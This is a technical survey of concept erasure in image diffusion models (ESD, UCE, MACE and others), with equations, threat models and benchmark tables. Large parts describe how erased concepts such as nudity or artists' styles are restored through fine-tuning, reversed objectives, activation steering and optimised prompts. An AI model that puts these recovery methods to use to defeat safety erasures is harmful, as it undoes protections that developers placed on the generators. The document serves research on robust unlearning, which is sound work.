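# Restoring erased concepts in image generators by fine-tuning, and defences against it

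## How concepts are erased from image generators, and who can undo it

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style, a cartoon character, nudity or, in many experiments, something as harmless as a golf ball. It is needed because developers train text-to-image models on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, which include explicit and copyrighted material. Starting again with cleaner data is expensive. According to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), retraining Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of this research, would take over 150,000 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore look for ways to alter the finished model.

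Filtering the output takes even fewer resources, and it works as long as users can reach the model only through a company's servers. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, but anyone who had the code could switch it off. Erasure instead changes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so every copy carries the change. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further, which often brings the concept back, sometimes unintentionally. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) therefore went too far in concluding that users could not circumvent its method even with access to the weights.

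### From noise to picture

A diffusion model draws by removing noise. During training, the developer takes a picture $x$, mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and trains a neural network to predict the noise from the mixture. A step number $t$ sets the proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network also receives the caption $c$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

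$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

The prompt enters the image generator through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and each cross-attention layer multiplies those vectors by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get "keys" and "values". The match between a word's key and a region of the half-finished picture determines how much the word affects that region, and the word's value determines what it contributes there.

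The same network can also predict noise with no prompt at all, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. The difference between its two predictions isolates what the prompt adds. Image generators exaggerate this difference when they draw, a trick called classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

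Flow-matching models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity (the direction and speed of travel between noise and picture) instead of noise, as *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the straight-line version, in which training mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ as $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t)x_0$, and the loss compares the network's output with $x_1 - x_0$.

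### ESD: training the model away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, turns guidance around. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Write $\epsilon^*_0$ for the noise that the original network predicts with no prompt, and $\epsilon^*_c$ for the noise it predicts when the prompt is the concept. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and rewriting the gradients as noise predictions gives a target for what the new model should predict when the prompt is the concept:

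$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_0 - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_0)$$

The term in brackets is the same difference that guidance uses, but it is subtracted here. Suppose that for one entry of the picture the original network predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 for "golf ball". The difference is 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the new model's target for "golf ball" is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Guidance then amplifies this reversal. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45 for the original model and 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05 for the erased one, if the erased model's no-prompt prediction stays at 0.2.

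The procedure needs only the concept's name, not photographs. The model being trained generates half-finished images of golf balls, and a frozen copy of the original model makes both predictions for each image. The optimiser then moves the trained model towards the target. Training takes 1,000 steps, with one image per step. The method has two main variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so the erasure depends on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. This makes it suitable for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes all the weights except cross-attention and affects the concept however the user words the request.

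In a test on ten kinds of object, ESD-u cut the share of "golf ball" images that a classifier recognised as golf balls from 97.4% to 5.8%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 76.1% to 65.6%. Erasing "church" was much less effective, lowering recognition only from 73.8% to 54.2%, apparently because the training removed crosses but left the buildings. Raising $\eta$ erases the target more thoroughly but does more damage to everything else. When the team erased nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

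### UCE: rewriting the attention matrices

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, involves no training. It changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$. The developer lists phrases to edit (set $E$), gives each a harmless destination, and lists phrases to preserve (set $P$). "Van Gogh", for instance, might get the destination "art". If $c_i$ is the text vector for "Van Gogh" and $v_i^*$ is what the old matrix produced for "art", the new matrix $W$ should solve

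$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so the answer comes out in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

After the edit, the words "Van Gogh" produce roughly the signal that "art" used to produce. The calculation takes less than a minute. However, the second bracket has an inverse only if the listed phrases span the whole space of text vectors. Later formulations of UCE therefore add a penalty on the overall change in $W$, which guarantees that the inverse exists, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes.

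Because $W$ is a single linear map, erasing "Van Gogh" also moves phrases with nearby vectors unless the preserve list holds them in place. This limits how many concepts can be erased from one model. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. Image quality stayed near the original's up to about 100 erasures but had collapsed at 500.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, write ESD, UCE and similar methods in one form. A forget set stands for what the model should lose and a retain set for what it should keep, and erasure minimises

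$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

ESD has only the forget term, and UCE has both. Strictly, the forget set for golf balls would be every training image that contains one, and the ideal result would be a model trained without those images. Such a set is hard to compile for a style or an object, so in practice the forget set is usually a phrase plus some generated images.

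Four other methods come up often in work on fine-tuning:

- MACE, by Lu and colleagues, edits the attention matrices so that neighbouring words stop carrying traces of the concept, then trains one small add-on per concept and merges up to 100 of them into the model.
- SalUn, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, describe, retrains only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, by default half of them.
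- SPM, from Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, places a very thin corrective adapter beside the original weights and leaves those weights intact.
- Receler, from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, inserts small "erasers" after the cross-attention layers, 0.37% of the size of the main network, and trains them against prompts that an optimiser has tuned to get round them.

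Users who have their own copy of a model may be able to undo an erasure that relies on add-ons by deleting them. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that deleting Receler's erasers restores the original model. The same is presumably true of SPM when its adapters ship as separate parts.

Much of this work is also tied to older models. ESD's formula assumes noise predictions, so *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of a comparison on FLUX. However, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method called EraseAnything that applies an ESD-style loss to velocity predictions instead of noise predictions, and *GEM* (2026) runs its own version of ESD on FLUX. *GEM* still omits Receler, whose existing code does not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over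 to these newer models.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning a model means continuing to train it, from its finished weights, on a smaller set of data. People do this so that the model can draw their product, their dog or their company's house style. They normally reuse the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}$, which measures only how well the network predicts noise on the new pictures. It has no term that protects an earlier erasure, so training can make a change to the weights that lowers the error on the new pictures even if that change also restores golf balls.

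Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so many users turn to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

$$\hat W = W + BD, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{in}}\times r},\quad D \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{out}}},\quad r \ll \min(d_{\text{in}}, d_{\text{out}})$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank $r$ of 4, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a small file that users can share, switch on and off, or add permanently to $W$. MACE's small add-ons are LoRA modules, so the same tool can erase concepts or teach new ones.

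### Three people who might fine-tune

The first case is an honest user who downloads a model from which golf balls have been erased and fine-tunes it on photographs of her own pottery. She can inspect and change every weight, but she has no interest in golf balls and probably doesn't know they were erased, so she will not check whether they have returned. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) treats this case as a separate threat, because erased concepts can come back even when the new data are unrelated to them. Here, "resurgence" means the return of a concept after harmless fine-tuning, as distinct from deliberate relearning.

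A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less access, because the company keeps the weights on its own machines. The customer uploads captioned pictures, perhaps picks a few settings, and can then send prompts to the customised model. Apart from his own data, he sees only the images it produces, and he can change only the data and those settings. The company can defend against a dishonest customer by screening the uploads, choosing the training algorithm, limiting how far the weights move, testing the result for erased concepts and filtering the output. It loses most of these defences if it lets the customer download the finished weights.

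The adversary has the model's weights and wants to restore the erased concept. She chooses the training images, their order, which layers to train and how long to train them. She can also remove add-ons and retry as often as she likes without being observed. In the attack that Gao and colleagues model, the fine-tuning data come from the forget set itself. Erasure can keep a concept from her only if the developer never released the unerased model. Anyone can already download the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, so nobody needs to attack an erased copy, and the experiments on Stable Diffusion are stand-ins for cases where the unerased model was never released.

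A claim of robustness may cover only some of these people. In the main tests in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026), the strongest attacker knows the weights and the erasure method but works only through prompts. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues) used this kind of attack to expose weaknesses in many erased models. Mansi, Kori and colleagues separately evaluate whether changing the weights recovers the concept. Kumar and colleagues call their method persistent under "white-box access", meaning access to the model's insides, because it replaces a layer that the model cannot run without. This prevents an attacker from simply removing the erasure, but withstanding an attacker who trains the weights is harder.

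### What the measures catch and miss

Four measures recur in this research, all based on the generated images rather than the model's weights. A model that has lost a concept can therefore get the same score as one that still has it but doesn't show it in its images.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which a detector finds the erased concept in the resulting image. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of prompts and a detector $D$ that returns 1 or 0 for the image $I_c$,

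$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} D(I_c)$$

Researchers also compute the attack success rate for prompts not designed as attacks. The choice of prompts greatly affects the rate, as some of Mansi and colleagues' results for models with nudity erased show. The second column uses I2P, a standard set of prompts associated with inappropriate images, and the third uses prompts that an algorithm optimised against each model.

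| Model | ASR, I2P prompts | ASR, optimised prompts | Change in FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unerased | 17.9% | 79.7% | 0 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 76.1% | 1.47 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 10.3% | 43.0% | 1.28 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 17.6% | 0.09 | 29.4 |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 32.0% | 27.31 | 26.2 |

ESD's ASR of 14% is not much lower than the unerased model's 17.9%. A low ASR can also come from a damaged model. SalUn has the lowest figure in the second column but by far the worst image quality. Fan and colleagues themselves warn against judging unlearning by a single metric.

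Researchers usually measure the erasure of objects by classifier accuracy. They generate several hundred images of "a golf ball", for example, and count how many an image classifier labels as golf balls. Some papers instead report the percentage not labelled as golf balls and call it unlearning accuracy. Either figure means little without the unerased model's result for comparison. Unerased Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable cassette player only 15.6% of the time, so erasing cassette players looks easy. Classifiers also respond to distinctive details, so they may not label a church without crosses as a church. Results sometimes differ between laboratories too. For ESD on "church", Gandikota and colleagues found 54.2% of images still recognisable, while Fan and colleagues' figures imply 1.4%.

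Style is harder to identify than objects. In the ESD user study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Genuine works by that artist averaged only 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and real works by similar artists 3.16. After erasure with ESD, the imitations averaged 1.12. Since people are unsure how to judge style, even a perfect style classifier would only match an uncertain judgement.

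The CLIP score uses a separate model, CLIP, which turns texts and images into vectors that lie close together when they match. Researchers want a low score between the erased concept's name and the images generated from it, and high scores for other concepts. The score is a crude measure. On ordinary captions, five versions of Stable Diffusion in the ESD paper scored between 0.1583 and 0.1594, and real photographs scored lower, at 0.1561. Papers also use different scales, which is why the table above has scores around 30.

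FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a large batch of generated images with a batch of reference images. It summarises each batch by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of features from an image-recognition network:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but FID does not measure whether an image fits its prompt, and an average over thousands of captions can hide the loss of a few neighbouring concepts. FID can even improve after an erasure. ESD-u with nudity erased scored 13.68, compared with 14.50 for the original model. ESD-u's developers suggest this may be because the reference photographs contained no nudity either.

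It helps to combine measures, as Aladawi and colleagues do. They count a concept as revived only when, at the same checkpoint, the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the unerased model's and a classifier recognises the concept in at least 30% of images. They also measure before any fine-tuning starts, because the erasure itself may have failed. In their run of UCE on golf balls, 80% of the images still showed a golf ball before the attack began.

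## Suppressed or removed: what an erased model still contains

When an erased generator draws an empty lawn for the prompt "a golf ball on grass", the concept may have been suppressed or removed. A suppressed concept no longer appears in the images, but the model's weights still hold most of what is needed to draw it. If the concept has been removed from the weights, relearning it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time.

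The way to tell them apart is to measure that cost. A tester needs the erased model and a control, ideally a model trained from scratch on the same data without any golf balls. She fine-tunes both on the same golf ball pictures in the same way, and counts the steps each needs before, say, 80% of its images show a recognisable golf ball:

$$r = \frac{N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{control}}}$$

A ratio $r$ near 1 indicates removal, and a ratio far below 1 indicates suppression. If the control needed 2,000 steps and the erased model 50, $r$ would be 0.025. The tester can also give both models the same amount of training and compare their scores. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues use this comparison to define resistance to tampering in *From Dormant to Deleted*. An erased model is resistant if, after the same relearning, it does no better than the control on the forgotten examples.

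The control matters because a model that has never seen a golf ball can still draw white spheres, dimpled surfaces and lawns, and may need only a few pictures to learn to combine them. Slow relearning can also mislead, because an erasure that damages the whole model may make it slow to learn anything. The tester should therefore also check that both models learn an unrelated new object at a similar speed.

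### A gate and a feature

A toy model shows why suppression is so cheap to undo. Let $h$ be a feature that represents golf balls, and let $a$ be a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output, which is $a \times h$. In the original model $a = 1$. Erasure sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $h$ intact. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(ah-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target, and a step size of 0.1, each training step changes the gate to

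$$a - 0.1\,(ah - y)\,h$$

For golf balls, let $h = 2$ and $y = 2$. At the first step the output is 0, the error is −2 and the gradient is −4, so $a$ rises to 0.4. The next two steps take it to 0.64 and 0.784. The output is then 1.57, against a target of 2, although training has changed only one number.

Now suppose the owner trains only on pottery, which passes through the same gate with $h = 1$ and $y = 1$. The gate opens more slowly, to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three steps. By then the golf ball output has risen from 0 to 0.54, even though the training data contains no golf balls. Getting the gate past 0.9 takes 22 steps with pottery, compared with 5 with golf balls. Resurgence in real image generators could work like this if harmless and erased concepts share gates.

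If erasure has instead destroyed the feature, $h = 0$ for golf balls. The gradient on the gate is then (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, so golf ball pictures cannot change it. Pottery pictures still open the gate, but the golf ball output stays at zero because $h$ is zero. Training has to rebuild $h$ in the layers below, which in a real network means adjusting many weights and having enough pictures to determine them. A model that never saw golf balls starts from much the same position, so $r$ is close to 1.

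From their design alone, UCE and ESD-x appear to suppress concepts rather than remove them, since they leave the network outside cross-attention untouched. ESD-u alters that part, so its design doesn't show whether a concept is suppressed or removed. There is also some direct evidence that structure survives erasure. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, fine-tuned several erased models and found a group of attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose outputs consistently stayed closer to the original model's than those of other heads.

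### Searching erased generators for what is left

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two models of how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the generator towards the concept, but the generator could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the concept, but images of it have become so unlikely that the generator produces something similar instead.

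They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, they tested gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to do worse on the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy towards the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. RECE and STEREO search for inputs that bring the concept back and erase those as well. The last column of the table gives recognition of unrelated concepts. The other columns give the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

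| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned text vector | Completing an image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

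On ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear successful. The other tests reveal differences, and the three methods that resist them best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. A method can still resist one test and do worse on another. STEREO resists a learned text vector, but recognition rises when the original model draws more of the picture before the STEREO model finishes it. Recognition is 3.2% when the original model draws the first 5 of 50 steps, as in the table, and 21.2% when it draws the first 10.

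The inputs used in these tests may supply some of the recovered concept, so the results don't show exactly how much remains in the weights. For the learned text vector, an optimiser adjusts the input until the erased model reproduces example pictures. People also use this technique to teach generators new subjects, so some of the 71.2% for UCE could be new learning. Another test supplies a half-finished image from the original model, which may already contain the outline of a church. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) takes pictures of an erased concept, recovers starting noise from which the erased model can redraw them, and finds that this noise is still plausible. But the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture and may carry much of the picture itself.

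Adding noise is the strongest of these tests because the noise carries no information about the concept. The experimenters add extra random noise to the half-finished image after each step, generate several versions, and keep the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. This selection raises the score, and ordinary samplers with the usual amount of randomness already scored 13% to 21% for UCE and the two versions of ESD. But choosing the best of several images cannot produce a recognisable French horn from a model that cannot draw one. The test is therefore good evidence that UCE and ESD do not fully remove the concept, although it does not show how much remains.

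*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore erased concepts by changing the network's internal activity. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This identifies features that respond to "cat" in the original model and respond less after erasure. A fixed pattern built from those features is then added to the erased model's activity as it generates images. Cats returned in 74% of images for ESD-x and 76% for UCE, and bicycles in 100% for both, while random patterns of the same size restored neither. Van Gogh's style returned in only 12% of images for ESD-x and 15% for UCE, compared with 68% in the original model, and Monet's did not return at all. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the table reports, for each case, the better test result from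 two ways of choosing layers. Shi and colleagues also accept that the pattern, which comes from the original model, may itself supply the missing content.

### Fine-tuning as the test

None of these tests changes the weights, whereas those in *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) do. Liu and Zhang erased ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore each by brief fine-tuning. One method was DreamBooth, a common personalisation technique that teaches a generator a subject from a handful of pictures. The other reversed ESD's training objective to push the model towards the concept. The table shows average recognition over the ten objects.

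| Erasure method | Original | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

ESD lowered golf balls from 93.25% to 0%, and fine-tuning with the reversed objective brought them back to 95.25%. Restoring the cassette player took between four and just over six minutes on one graphics card. UCE is a poorer test case for golf balls because it had lowered them only to 68.5%, and DreamBooth then reduced them further, to 15%.

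Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. They may well be right, but their experiment lacks a control model that never learned the concept, which both kinds of fine-tuning need. DreamBooth is designed to teach generators things they have never seen, such as a particular person's dog, and it does so in minutes. A Stable Diffusion model that had never learned golf balls might also reach 34%, the figure for DreamBooth on the ESD-erased model. The results for styles point to some new learning. The CLIP score for Rembrandt was 0.186 in the original model, 0.044 after ESD and 0.870 after DreamBooth. Recovery alone cannot explain a score so far above the original model's, unless the measure was faulty.

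The reversed objective probably needs a training target from the original model. ESD reverses the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction, so amplifying the erased model's own difference would push the images even further from golf balls. The paper's formula also uses a different symbol for the target's weights than for the erased model's. If so, the erased model was trained to match one that could still draw golf balls, and the return to 76.68% is weak evidence of what it had kept.

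Even so, fine-tuning recovered the Van Gogh style, which the internal intervention mostly missed. It raised the ESD-erased model's Van Gogh score from 0.055 to 0.191, just above the original 0.189. So when Shi and colleagues fail to bring back a style, the reason may only be that they used the wrong pattern.

### Image classifiers, where a control is affordable

A control for Stable Diffusion would require the expensive retraining that erasure is meant to avoid. Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so much of the properly controlled evidence comes from them. However, these experiments test how well a model recognises a class, and the results may not apply to drawing it.

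Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked at what happens inside a classifier when it unlearns a class such as "airplane". A classifier first turns a picture into a list of features. Its last layer then multiplies these by one vector of weights per class, and the class with the highest score wins. In a well-trained classifier the features of all airplane pictures lie close to one average, $\mu$, and the weight vector for "airplane" points in the same direction. If the features stay put, Gao, Unal and colleagues prove, unlearning by raising the error on airplanes turns that vector around:

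$$w_{\text{airplane}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Airplane pictures now match "airplane" as poorly as possible, although their features are as distinct as before. In the toy model, this corresponds to a gate with a negative value. Training only the last layer was enough to produce the accuracies expected of unlearning. With random-label unlearning, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten class, accuracy fell to 0% on that class and stayed at 93.39% on the others. Updating the whole network gave 0% and 92.93%, so the usual scores don't show whether a classifier's features have changed.

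They then measured what the features still contained with a linear probe, which freezes the features and trains a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten classes. For one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, random-label unlearning and SalUn both reduced accuracy at the output to 0%. The probe restored accuracy to about 92.5%, close to the original 94%.

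This result does not by itself show that the model retained the class, because a control classifier trained from scratch without the class also scores 0% on it at the output, and a probe on the control's features still reaches 77.35%. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes in several settings. Tiny-ImageNet is a larger dataset with 200 classes, and SCRUB is an unlearning method that trains the model to diverge from its old predictions on the forgotten data.

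| Classes forgotten | Original | Never trained on them | Random-label | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.02% | 77.35% | 92.49% | 92.57% | 74.79% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.00% | 85.20% | 79.00% | 77.80% | 72.40% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.90% | 60.94% | 72.08% | 72.66% | 66.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.08% | 30.36% | 57.82% | 56.52% | 56.90% |

When one class of CIFAR-10 is forgotten, SalUn scores 92.57 points, but a control model never trained on that class scores about 77. Only the remaining 15 points suggest that something survived, and SCRUB scores below the control. For a single class of CIFAR-100, the control beats even the original model, so a high score there is not evidence that anything survived. The gap to the control is widest in the last row, where 20 classes were forgotten together and the control reaches only 30%. One plausible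 reason is that training on the other 99 classes of CIFAR-100 already gives a model nearly every feature needed for the missing one, while removing 20 classes together leaves fewer substitutes.

The probe also trains on every available picture of the forgotten class. It therefore measures how much can be read from the features given plenty of data, but gives little indication of how easily an attacker could relearn the class.

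Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compare models' features directly with those of ten classifiers retrained without the forgotten class. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, another retrained classifier scored 0.800 on pictures of the forgotten class, and the original model scored 0.580. After SCRUB was applied, the model scored 0.517, so by this measure it was less like a model that never saw the class than the original was. They also found that classifiers with such mismatches were at risk of recovering the class when fine-tuned on a few examples of it. But a mismatch alone doesn't show that the class survived. A model treated with a method called Amnesiac scored 0.087, which may just mean that the method scrambled its features.

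### Forgotten pictures that come back by themselves

Siddiqui and colleagues avoid much of the problem with related knowledge by choosing more carefully what to forget. They made a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures, and picked atypical airplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Typical airplanes would have made the experiment uninformative, because a classifier trained on the other 4,500 gets nearly all of the 500 right without having seen them.

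A control model retrained without the pictures to be forgotten classified about 50% of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, brought the original model down to roughly the same level, which counts as success by the usual standard. After further training on the retained pictures alone, the control stayed at about 50%, but the unlearned models rose to nearly 100% on the forgotten pictures, even though the further training did not include them.

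Related knowledge cannot explain this, since the control had the same knowledge and received the same training. The unlearned models must have kept specific information about the forgotten pictures, and training on retained data made it usable again, much as pottery opens the golf ball gate in the toy model. The effect was a little weaker when the team used pictures the model had never trained on instead of the retained ones. It was strongest for methods that had barely changed the weights, and Siddiqui and colleagues based a defence on this observation. The same pattern appeared with a larger network, with CIFAR-100 and with higher-resolution pictures.

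The model recovered a set of memorised exceptions here, and it could recognise airplanes throughout. Erasing golf balls from a generator is meant to remove the whole category, and it isn't clear that a whole category would come back in the same way.

### Does recoverable mean never removed?

A concept's quick return doesn't show that it was never removed if a model without the concept would have learned it just as quickly. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this comparison in very small image generators. They used several methods to erase the digit 1 from a model that draws handwritten digits and male faces from a model that draws faces. They then briefly trained each erased model on 20 examples of the erased class, and did the same with a control model that had never had that class. They measured the increase in how often each erased model generated the class, as a multiple of the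 control's increase.

For the digit 1, the erased models recovered between 0 and 0.32 times as much as the control. Removal alone doesn't explain this, because the erased models learned the digit more slowly than a model that had never seen it. Without a test on another new shape, it is hard to know whether they resisted the digit 1 in particular or had become slow to learn in general. For male faces, the erased models recovered between 1.33 and 1.53 times as much as the control. An advantage would be expected if the concept had been suppressed, but this one is modest, probably because a generator of female faces already has most of what it needs to draw male ones. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the exact values don't mean much.

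Mandal and Gottwald also used ESD on a larger diffusion model, for which a control was too expensive to train. They report that the erased model was particularly resistant to relearning from a few examples. This seems to conflict with the quick recoveries in Liu and Zhang. The two teams used different models and relearning methods, and either difference could explain the conflict.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports another controlled comparison, using language models. Models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic relearned it quickly when fine-tuned. The experimenters then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. This student showed the same unlearning behaviour but relearned substantially more slowly. Two models can therefore behave similarly and still differ greatly in how much fine-tuning they need to relearn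 what was removed. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it mostly did not pick up knowledge that remained in the teacher's weights without appearing in those outputs.

Suppression is the best explanation of what ESD-x and UCE do to Stable Diffusion, because they change little of the network and erased objects often reappear when only noise is added. But none of these studies measured $r$ for Stable Diffusion, and figures such as the return from 0.48% to 76.68% can't replace that measurement.

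A ratio of 1 would not necessarily stop an attacker, either. If a generator never trained on images of golf balls can learn to draw one in five minutes, perfect removal delays an attacker by only five minutes. This matters less to an artist who wants her pictures' influence removed from the model than to a developer who wants to prevent users from generating a concept at all. The developer needs a model that learns the concept more slowly than an untouched control would, but still learns other things at a normal speed.

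## Why harmless fine-tuning can bring a concept back

Resurgence is the return of an erased concept after harmless fine-tuning, as when fine-tuning on a potter's photographs of her bowls brings back golf balls. It is easier to interpret than deliberate relearning, where the training pictures show the erased concept and the model may learn some of it anew. Photographs of bowls cannot teach a model to draw golf balls, so the concept must have survived in the weights. The forgotten airplane pictures that came back in the classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues are an example.

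George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated material. That conclusion depends on training pictures that don't show the erased concept, and a photograph of a golf club may have a ball in the corner. According to the supplement, they used a classifier to discard training pictures that showed golf balls, and golf balls still returned to a model erased with ESD, though models erased with UCE, MACE and Receler mostly resisted.

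### The direction of a training step

Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the new pictures, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ for a loss that is low when the model avoids the erased concept, such as the distance from ESD's target. One step of gradient descent with a small step size $s$ changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - s\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

To first order, the two losses change by

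$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx -s\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\|^2, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} \approx -s\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$$

The loss on the new pictures falls. The erasure loss rises, which means the erasure starts to come undone, when

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} < 0$$

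Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of the pottery loss is (−3, 1) while that of the erasure loss is (2, 1). The dot product of the two gradients is −6 + 1 = −5. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the pottery loss lowers that loss by about 0.1 and raises the erasure loss by about 0.05. If the erasure gradient were (−2, 1) instead, the dot product would be 7, and training on pottery would strengthen the erasure.

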